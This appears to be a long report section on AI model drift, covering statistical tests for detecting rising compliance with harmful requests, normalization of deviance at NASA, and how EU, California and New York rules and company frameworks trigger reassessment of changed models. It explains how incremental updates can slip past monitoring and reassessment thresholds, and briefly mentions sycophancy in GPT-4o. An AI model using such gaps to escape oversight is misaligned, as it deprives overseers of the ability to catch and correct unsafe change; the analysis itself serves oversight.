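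Statisticians usually compare charts by the average number of measurements before an alarm. The table gives textbook values of this average for a single-point chart with limits at three standard errors and a cumulative sum chart with k at half a standard error and h at five standard errors. Both charts detect changes in either direction.

| Lasting shift (standard errors) | Single-point chart | Cumulative sum chart |
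|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At a rate of 1.0%, the standard error for a single version is about 0.3 percentage points. If the first update raised the rate to 1.3% and it stayed there, a developer that released one version a month would need almost four years on average to detect the increase with the single-point chart, and about ten months with the cumulative one. The single-point chart is slightly faster for large, sudden changes, so it makes sense to run both. The textbook values assume a sudden shift and a precisely known target, and neither assumption quite fits a model that drifts away from an imperfectly measured baseline.

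### Comparing what two versions produce

A chart of compliance rates tracks one behaviour, while another approach tests whether two versions' outputs differ at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* for customers who use a model through a supplier's interface and cannot inspect it. The supplier might have compressed the model to save money or added a hidden watermark to its text.

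Their method is a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy, collects several answers to each, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test that worked best uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a measure of similarity s between two texts, its square is

E[s(x, x′)] + E[s(y, y′)] − 2E[s(x, y)],

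where x and x′ are answers from one model, y and y′ are answers from the other, and E is the average. If the models are the same, answers from different models resemble each other as much as answers from one model do, and the expression is zero.

Even a simple measure of similarity between strings detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time with ten answers per prompt. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta released. They also published a million model outputs to help others develop better tests.

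Such a test needs only saved answers from the assessed version, so it still works after the supplier retires that version. It suits a customer who expects no change. It is less useful to a developer who has just released an update, because the developer already knows that the outputs differ, and with enough samples the test will always detect a difference.

*RADE*'s drift statistic, from 2026, is better suited to triggering a reassessment because it measures how often the outcome of a request changes, regardless of differences in wording. But it doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. Two versions that each comply with 1.0% of harmful requests may comply with entirely different ones, which gives a drift of 2% with no change in the overall rate. If the second version instead complied with none, the drift would be only 1%.

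A dangerous change can also be almost invisible in the outputs as a whole. If one in every thousand requests is harmful, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the rate of compliance with harmful requests alters the outcome of three requests in a million, while a new instruction to write shorter answers may alter nearly all responses. A test on ordinary traffic would detect the effect of the instruction immediately but would probably never detect the rise in compliance. The developer has to test harmful requests separately to find it.

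Rare behaviour is difficult to monitor. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of showing it. If a later version does it ten times as often, the chance is still below 10%, so tests of both versions will usually show no failures.

Behaviour that nobody tests can change without limit, as sycophancy did in GPT-4o. Adding tests covers more behaviour but produces more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The developer can require stronger evidence from each test to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but the chance of detecting the first rise in the twelve-update example then drops from about 16% to between 1% and 2%.

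## How organizations come to accept each departure as normal

A test can show that a system has become less safe, but people must decide whether the decline is acceptable, and their standard can also change in small steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The book popularized her term for the process, "normalization of deviance," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that "behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal and acceptable" to insiders.

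### The O-rings on the space shuttle

Two booster rockets, each a stack of steel segments, helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments (a field joint). Another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

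The design looked doubtful before the shuttle flew. In a pressure test in 1977, the joint opened slightly where the engineers had expected it to close, so it held the rings less tightly. A NASA engineer, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't think the movement would cause significant problems, and the design stayed the same.

The first damaged ring came back from the second flight, in November 1981. Hot gas had eroded it by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). NASA did not report this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 it formally acknowledged that the second ring might not work as a backup once pressure had built up in the booster. The shuttle's rules required a backup, so NASA waived that requirement for this joint in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Managers still relied on the second ring in most circumstances.

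After a flight in February 1984 damaged rings in two joints, NASA explicitly decided that erosion was no reason to hold up launches. It relied on Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and on a laboratory test showing that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. The margin was less than 6%, and the calculation applied only if the first ring sealed properly.

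Under the original design, any erosion was a sign that something had gone wrong, but the new analysis made later erosion of less than 0.090 inches a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion of a ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not raise it at the next top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
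| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past the first ring in two field joints; heat on a second ring for the first time | Accepted it because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint that never sealed, with 0.171 inches gone; 0.032 inches gone from the second ring | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each of the next six flights |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas past the first ring in two field joints; erosion in a nozzle joint | Did not raise it at the next top-level review |

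The decision after 51-C relied on the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982. The erosion on 51-B was almost twice the calculated maximum. NASA and Thiokol blamed a leak test too weak to reveal a bad seal and prescribed a stronger one. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested that the result also cast doubt on the analysis for the field joints. Another member suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, that the criteria for flying had risen as the damage increased, and Mulloy agreed.

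By then, damage was routine. The Commission's flight record shows ring erosion, ring heating or escaping gas in field or nozzle joints on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen.

### The launch decision

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was below freezing. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would make the rubber rings too stiff to seal in time. In a laboratory test at 50°F (10°C), a ring had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. The engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Even this cautious limit came from a precedent, and flight 51-C was a bad one.

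NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and one said he was appalled by it. In a private discussion at Thiokol, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position. He later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work.

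The record of earlier flights would have helped the engineers if they had analysed all of it. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, and saw no pattern because one of those flights had taken place at 75°F. Field joints had suffered damage or heating on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. The joint that failed on 28 January was at about 31°F.

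*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that compares the losses of the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, begins its explanation with the way the evidence arrived. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some serious incidents had unusual causes, such as record cold, that seemed unlikely to recur. Others happened so often that they looked like normal operation. NASA also had a schedule to keep and a budget to defend, so it stopped flying for clear threats but not for ambiguous ones.

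Vaughan stresses that the managers generally followed the rules and believed that doing so made the flights safe. They didn't hide the problem in the ordinary sense, but reviewers higher up depended on the project's own engineers for information, and each level passed on a shorter version. After flight 51-C, an 18-page briefing that mentioned the cold was reduced to a single chart that omitted it.

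### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost Columbia in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to regard foam strikes as damage to repair between flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the label "in-family", which NASA gave to problems it had seen before and believed it understood.

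The largest pieces came from a ramp of foam near the front of the tank. The board found such losses on seven of the 72 flights with adequate images, including Columbia's last. After a loss in October 2002, NASA declined for the first time to classify a known loss from the ramp as an anomaly. That classification would have required NASA to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. NASA asked for an explanation instead, and postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

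NASA justified continuing to fly by citing 112 flights without serious damage from foam. But only flights that lost foam from the ramp were evidence about this danger, and NASA counted three of those. Even if each loss had a 60% chance of causing disaster, all three flights would end safely about 6% of the time. NASA's presentation also wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed.

### When the standard and the system both move

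The aircraft described earlier changed under largely the same rules. In the O-ring case, NASA came to accept more damage while the joint's basic design stayed the same, so an anchored comparison of that design would have shown little change.

The two processes can also reinforce each other. NASA raised the air pressure in its leak test from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, to make sure the putty wasn't hiding a faulty seal. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and the holes directed hot gas at the rings. The share of flights with damage to the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could have this effect. Because they had already accepted some erosion, they did not treat more of it as a reason to reverse the change.

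The same could happen to the assistant in the twelve-update example, even with an anchored trigger. The fourth update brings its compliance rate to 2.2% and triggers a reassessment. The assessors see that no serious harm has followed, accept the new rate and reset the baseline. The eighth update triggers a second reassessment at 3.4%, and the twelfth triggers a third at 4.6%. The assistant ends up with the same compliance rate as under stepwise comparison, but it has now passed three full assessments. If the assessors had been bound by a fixed maximum of 2%, the assistant would have failed the first assessment.

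Precedents matter more when the people who want to proceed also classify the problem. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and the officials above him didn't know that it existed. Boeing similarly relied on precedent when it repeatedly argued that each 737 resembled the last. An AI company that classifies its own changes and called a similar one immaterial last month can easily argue for doing so again, and even honest engineers could find that argument convincing.

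### Other accounts of gradual decline

Vaughan's account centres on how colleagues come to share an interpretation. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, put more weight on how repeated success changes what people believe about the chance of future success. Engineers and managers, who have partly conflicting goals, keep adjusting the system as they try to learn from experience. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning, and argue that it lowers the chance of success and continues until something goes seriously wrong.

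A run of successes is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it may feel. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a fatal accident. If every flight had carried the same risk, that record would have been consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of a fatal accident as high as 12%.

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the engineer Jens Rasmussen emphasized pressure instead of belief. In his model, an organization operates in a space with three boundaries. Beyond one it goes out of business, beyond another its staff have too much work, and beyond the third it has accidents. Pressure to save money and effort pushes it away from the first two and therefore towards the third, even if nobody changes their mind about what is safe. According to the caption of his diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021),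 behaviour under such pressure "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) combines elements of these accounts, describing decline as a long series of small steps, each of which makes sense to people with limited resources and strong competitors. Regulators and safety departments can contribute by approving the steps. One of his main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000. The airline had repeatedly lengthened the time between lubrications of a screw mechanism in the tail, the regulator had accepted the changes, and the mechanism wore out.

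The accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a shared interpretation, outsiders who compare the system with its original requirements should help. They would help less against commercial pressure, because their employer is under the same pressure. Starbuck and Milliken's account suggests recording near misses as failures, so that a safe landing with a burnt O-ring doesn't make anyone more confident.

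### Hindsight, learning and prediction

Warnings are easier to recognize after an accident. Every shuttle mission had anomalies, and a senior NASA official recalled the boosters as one of the programme's least worrisome parts. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this comparison was possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's staff, judging one launch at a time, did not. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, reports the Commission's harsher verdict that managers had known, or should have known, that the booster joints were hazardous.

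Hindsight is a good reason to be careful about blame, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that the standard changed, because NASA and Thiokol had written down the design expectation and the 0.090-inch maximum before the accident. Some people also saw the danger at the time, including the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, who warned his management in writing in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had.

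Researchers seldom study organizations that relax an unnecessarily strict rule and never have an accident. We therefore don't know how often this kind of gradual acceptance ends badly.

Normalization is also hard to distinguish from learning. Levitt and March (1988) describe ordinary organizational learning as incremental and driven by outcomes, and NASA's handling of the O-rings fits that description. An original standard may be wrong, and experience is a legitimate reason to change it. According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen held that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who looks for violations after an accident will always find some.

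One way to tell the two apart is to look at what happens when a revised standard fails. A standard based on a real understanding of the problem implies a limit, and work should stop if that limit is exceeded until someone has explained why. NASA had such a limit, but flights continued after 51-B exceeded it. Applying this test still takes judgement, because NASA did have an explanation involving the leak test. But that explanation covered only one nozzle joint, and NASA still relied on the same analysis for the field joints after it had failed for the nozzle joint.

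These theories predict accidents poorly. They don't specify how many steps an organization can take before it has an accident, and a safe record can always mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift he described and the effect of various pressures. The simulation shows that the account is coherent, but not that it can forecast a failure in a particular organization.

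The Columbia board's report found the pattern that Vaughan's theory describes, but Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The board's endorsement is therefore not independent confirmation of her theory, and the foam record, which another chapter sets out, is better evidence.

### Growing trust in AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that AI companies are normalizing deviance. They treat the output of language models as reliable and safe, he says, even though the models do not follow instructions consistently and attackers can sometimes manipulate their output. The programmer Simon Willison endorsed this argument in December 2025.

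Users may also be coming to accept skipped checks as normal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its serious mistakes, and might stop checking if it is right often enough. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes a worker who asks an assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, sees the notice advising users to check with a professional, skims the answer and sends an email based on it anyway.

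Checking less can be reasonable when a system makes fewer mistakes, but users who cut back too far can miss more mistakes than before. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and its users check 90% of all answers, catching every error in the ones they check. Unnoticed errors then make up 1% of answers. If the error rate falls to 2% but users check only 20% of answers, that share rises to 1.6%.

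These writers make a plausible case that the conditions for normalization exist. They don't document a sequence like NASA's, in which incidents repeatedly violated a written expectation and the agency accepted each one. Without that record, growing trust could equally be a response to better products.

### Loosened commitments at AI companies

The changes to Anthropic's safety policy are more clearly documented. When the company doubled its evaluation interval in 2024, it cited the quality of the tests rather than arguing that earlier models had turned out to be harmless. This looks like a changed judgement, although twice as many updates can now accumulate between evaluations if the pace of releases stays the same.

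Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, which removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of a security standard, is harder to classify. The company may have concluded, after careful thought, that the standard was never suited to that threat. Or it may have come to tolerate weaker protection and rewritten the rule to match. To tell which, we would need to know how well Anthropic's security met the old standard and what its staff said about any shortfall before the amendment.

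Anthropic's 2026 decision to end its pledge to pause does not fit Vaughan's account well. Normalization works because people don't notice that they have lowered a standard, but Anthropic announced this change and defended it. Its argument about less careful competitors is closer to Rasmussen's account, in which competition moves an organization towards the boundary even if everyone can see it.

GovAI recounts the justification for the same rewrite, which was that the old policy discouraged the company from declaring a threshold crossed. Making it less burdensome to classify a system honestly may well produce more honest classifications, but it also means that each classification leads to less action.

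All three changes loosened a provision, and a reader who compared each version of the policy only with the one before would see a smaller shift than one who compared the latest with the first. But three selected changes can't show whether the policy as a whole became looser. A fair comparison with the first version would also have to count the provisions that became stricter.

OpenAI's record is mixed. Expert testers felt a vague unease before the GPT-4o update, which resembles the weak signals in Vaughan's account. But releasing the update was a single decision, and the company tightened its practice afterwards.

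The spread of goblins in ChatGPT's answers is closer to the O-ring sequence, because OpenAI accepted the first increase and the habit then grew. But OpenAI's account doesn't show anyone using the first acceptance to justify the second, which is how erosion became a precedent at NASA.

Evidence of that step would normally be in internal launch reviews. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that the data on Challenger were unusually extensive, and much of the material was available because a presidential commission had taken testimony and published the memos and review charts. AI companies mostly publish their final decisions and reasons, without the earlier discussions in which a precedent would appear.

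## What current AI rules and company frameworks count

The rules on when AI companies must reassess a changed system are public, unlike most of the companies' launch discussions. The table compares the main rules on four questions. It gives the date of each company policy because companies revise them often.

| Rule | What triggers a reassessment | Baseline | Do earlier small changes count? | Who decides first? |
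|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | The assessed version | Not expressly | The provider |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Grounds to believe that the safety justification no longer holds | The last report on the model | Yes, on the most natural reading | The developer |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | The developer chooses | Only if the developer's criteria count them | The developer |
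| Anthropic, 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | The last model assessed in full | Yes | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The passage of three to six months | None needed | Yes, at each report | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, or certain significant changes to an existing one | Partly the existing safety reports | Partly | OpenAI |
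| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A new model, or a later version with materially greater abilities | Not specified | Not specified | Google DeepMind |

None of the laws includes an instruction like the FAA's to judge a change together with all relevant earlier ones, but some can have a similar effect in other ways.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education or border control, and AI that serves as a safety component of products such as machinery. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. In July 2026, the EU postponed these rules through an amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital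 Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Under the European AI Act, a substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment (European Commission, *Article 43*). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system reaches the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (quoted in Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

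Both parts of the definition refer to the assessed version, so the baseline does not move with each release. The definition's weakness is that it refers to "a change", in the singular. A provider can examine each update, conclude that it does not affect compliance, and never check whether all the updates together do.

Whether this allows changes to accumulate without reassessment depends on how definite the requirement is. Suppose a provider declares that its system is at least 93% accurate, assessors measure 95%, and each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. The seventh update affects compliance because it brings accuracy down to 92.9%, even though it is no larger than the others. Compliance is a property of the whole system, so a fixed limit accounts for the accumulated decline without anyone having to add up the steps.

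The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. That figure can serve as the limit if it stays the same between assessments. A provider that revises the figure with every update would also be changing the limit. Many other requirements, such as effective human oversight, have no comparable figure, so the provider has to rely on judgement.

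The European Commission's *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, suggests a stricter test. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a change of operating system as an example. Read literally, it would require reassessment after many ordinary updates, so few small changes could accumulate without one. But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and cannot override them.

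*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues against such a broad reading because it could discourage providers from improving their systems. It says routine changes should remain outside the rule, but acknowledges that this could leave the framework with little effect and suggests a periodic check on accumulated change as a possible remedy. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, though the author takes sole responsibility for the content.

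The provider makes the first decision about whether a modification is substantial. For many of the listed uses, it can also carry out the new assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. It may not have to repeat every test, because the EU's general guide to product rules, as CERRE explains, lets a manufacturer reuse tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This has the same weakness as aviation's practice of upgrading only the affected areas. If earlier updates have gradually changed an aspect that the latest one does not affect, the old test results may no longer describe it.

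The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promises guidelines on substantial modification, which CERRE still described as forthcoming in June 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk. Even final guidelines would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

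### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid later reassessments by describing future changes in the initial assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. This makes sense if the assessors have examined the whole range of versions that the documented changes allow. CERRE says the system must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

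How much change such a plan permits depends on how the provider writes the limits. One plan for the system above might allow each retraining to reduce accuracy by up to 0.5 points from the previous version. Another might require accuracy to stay at or above 93%. Twelve updates that each reduced accuracy by 0.3 points would all satisfy the first plan and leave the system at 91.4%. The seventh would violate the second plan by taking accuracy below 93%. An assessor who approves the first plan has in effect approved a stepwise trigger with no limit on the total loss of accuracy.

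CERRE describes the scope of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the provider, because a broader assessment leaves fewer later changes that need a new one. Skipping those later reassessments is justified only if the assessors tested the system across the broader range, rather than merely accepting a broader description of it.

Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining a system or giving it a new interface may not require a new assessment, yet may change how much people should rely on its output. For example, a doctor who has learned where a diagnostic program tends to err may be relying on knowledge of an earlier version.

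### A recruitment tool after a year of updates

CERRE illustrates the borderline with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. CERRE then describes four separate, more ambiguous changes. Suppose instead that all four happen to the same system within a year:

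- The retailer uses it for every job it advertises.
- The retailer retrains it each month on the previous twelve months of applications.
- The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

The monthly retraining shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Each training set shares eleven of its twelve months with the previous one, so successive sets would look almost identical. After a year, the current set shares no months with the one used to train the assessed version, and applicants, job descriptions and the retailer's preferences may all have changed.

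The changes also come from two organizations. An organization that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, but the retailer's changes and the vendor's changes may each fall short of that threshold. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about its modifications, according to CERRE, so both may be unaware of the total change. Aviation has a similar problem when independent companies modify the same design, although the FAA approves each major modification.

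A system's effects can even change when nobody modifies it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, the third uses it to set alarm thresholds for monitoring patients on the ward, and the fourth helps allocate beds. The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update follows a plan approved in advance and makes the estimates more accurate for elderly people.

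But the meaning of "high risk" has shifted slightly, so the third system may now set its alarms badly even though it has not changed. If all four systems were parts of one aircraft, the FAA would examine the areas affected by a change. Under the AI Act they are four products, each with its own assessment, and it is unclear who should reassess the combination.

### Systems that were on the market first

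Older systems may never undergo a first assessment. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later undergoes "significant changes". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, according to the European Commission's draft, but a private employer's hiring software has no such deadline.

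This trigger matters more than the one for substantial modification because these systems have never passed a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no assessed version to serve as the baseline. If providers compare each release with the one before, they could completely rebuild an old system over several years and remain outside the rules. Comparing each release with the version on the market at the cut-off date would prevent this. The draft repeats the phrase "significant changes in their designs" without defining it or specifying a baseline. Providers also have a reason to keep each change small, much as aircraft manufacturers had a reason to keep amending old type certificates.

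### When a system remains the same

The Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one. Ferrario, a researcher in AI ethics at the University of Zürich, argues that this is a sufficient condition for a system to count as new, but not a full criterion for when a changed system remains the same. The Act also has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same, for instance when a provider sells two variants.

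Ferrario proposes that a system persists if three things stay the same: its function, the requirements for its proper functioning, and the overall degree to which it meets those requirements. He applies this criterion to a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When a respiratory disease begins to affect mainly older people, the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce unfair treatment by age, and a feature that explains decisions by describing what would have changed them. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee.

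Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless for talking to families. By Ferrario's criterion, the clinicians are probably right unless the provider had planned for these changes. The requirements have changed, and the retraining probably reflects a decline in how well the program met them. A reassessment trigger based on accuracy alone would have missed these changes.

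Ferrario's criterion still requires choosing a baseline. If each version were exactly the same as the one before, the latest would also be the same as the first. But hardly any retrained system performs exactly as well as before, so a workable rule has to allow small differences. Differences of less than one point per update can add up to more than one point, as in the twelve-update example. The criterion compares a system at any two times, so it can detect accumulated change if one of those times is always the date of the last assessment.

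Combining all the requirements into one overall level can also hide a decline in one of them. If accuracy and fairness have equal weight, a three-point gain in accuracy offsets a three-point loss in fairness, and the level stays the same. A regulator would need a separate limit for each requirement it does not want the provider to trade away.

It also matters whether copies in use at the same time are still the same program, because the provider in the example has licensed its program to twelve institutions. If each retrains its copy on local patients, one assessment may soon cover twelve different programs, and finding a fault in one will tell the provider little about the others. Kwon and Casper describe the same branching inside AI companies, where one assessed model can become several variants that develop separately. Each branch needs its own measure of cumulative change.

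Agents that revise their own memory or instructions are even harder to fit into a rule about modifications. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent does not currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. Under this interpretation, which is the paper's own, the provider would be in breach even if no single change was substantial, and being unable to measure the drift would be no excuse. As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI, had published no guidance on behaviour that changes during operation.

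### Compute thresholds for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which many products run. Anyone who modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a modification as an indicator of such a change if it used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

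The indicator refers to the compute used for "the modification", so read literally, it counts each modification separately. Suppose the original model took 100 units of compute to train and a company fine-tunes it four times, using 30 units each time. No single step reaches the threshold of 33.3 units, but the total of 120 exceeds the original compute. If the regulator added the steps together, the total would pass the threshold at the second step. If four companies modified the model in turn, each using 30% of the compute already used for the version it received, the increases would compound, and the last version would have taken almost 2.9 times the original compute.

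Adding up compute would still miss most of the changes that matter for safety. In the SafeAnchor experiments, ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a small model's refusals, and this kind of fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train the model.

### Reading "materially undermined" against the last report

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report that includes their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 of the Code's safety and security chapter, they must update the report when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include giving the model access to more tools and increasing the compute it uses to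 answer.

Kwon and Casper argue that this can fail for a model under continuous development, because the developer may describe each change as "immaterial in isolation". A company might realistically do this, but on its most natural reading the measure concerns the justification in the Model Report rather than the size of the latest change. Because the developer wrote that justification about a particular version, the relevant question is whether it still holds for the current version, however many changes lie between the two.

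Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot seriously help an amateur carry out cyberattacks because it fails at least 90% of a set of test tasks. At the time of the report, it fails 97%. Each update lowers the failure rate by one percentage point, and the eighth brings it to 89%. The stated justification no longer holds, so Measure 7.6 applies even though each update changed the rate by only one point.

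This reading works well only if the justification is specific. If the developer had written only that the model's abilities were limited, it could hold that view through many more updates. The developer also needs reason to believe something has changed, and it may have none if it never tests the current model against the one it reported on.

Measure 1.2 partly addresses this by requiring evaluations throughout the model's life, when training compute, compute used to answer, or access to tools and other affordances crosses a threshold chosen by the signatory. These evaluations can be lighter than a full assessment. If each one sets a new baseline, the thresholds become stepwise, measuring only the change since the last light evaluation rather than the total since the last full assessment.

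The Code also requires signatories to update the Model Reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception, which uses an anchored comparison, applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. Kwon and Casper's problem should therefore not normally last more than six months for these models.

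Kwon and Casper's objection is stronger for models that a company uses only internally, which are the subject of their paper. If the company has written no Model Report, there is no baseline and no justification for later changes to undermine. Kwon and Casper state that the Code requires these detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market, so for internal models regulators mainly see the company's general safety framework. But they also read the Act as treating most models in internal operational use as placed on the market, because companies normally build them into larger systems. On that reading, the duty to write a report would seem to apply to those models too. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a company could plausibly argue that its internal models have no reported baseline.

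The AI Office can now check developers' judgements. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A request for the test results behind each "immaterial" classification would show whether a developer had ever looked at the total change. But a regulator can only ask about a series of changes if it knows the series exists.

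### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (quoted by Kwon and Casper). These disclosures are public reports on the model and its risks, due when the developer releases the model.

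The laws let developers choose which earlier version of a model to measure changes against. In a version of Kwon and Casper's case, a company assesses a model at the end of January, then updates it every day in February, and each update raises its score on some dangerous capability by 0.2%. Under the company's framework, a model might count as substantially modified only if a single update raises the score by 5%. No update would come close, although the score would be 5.8% higher after 28 days. If the framework instead measured the 5% from the last disclosed version, the model would reach the threshold on the 25th day. The provisions that Kwon and Casper cite don't rule out either approach.

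Under these laws, many small changes can therefore add up without triggering a reassessment, but this is not inevitable. Because the criteria are public, outsiders can check which baseline a company has chosen and criticize it if it is stepwise. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so an anchored criterion would have some legal force once published.

Better criteria would still not solve the case Kwon and Casper describe, because their system stays inside the company. Both laws require public reports only when a model is deployed, which they define as making it available to a third party. A company that never released the March version would not have to publish a report on it, no matter how much the system had changed.

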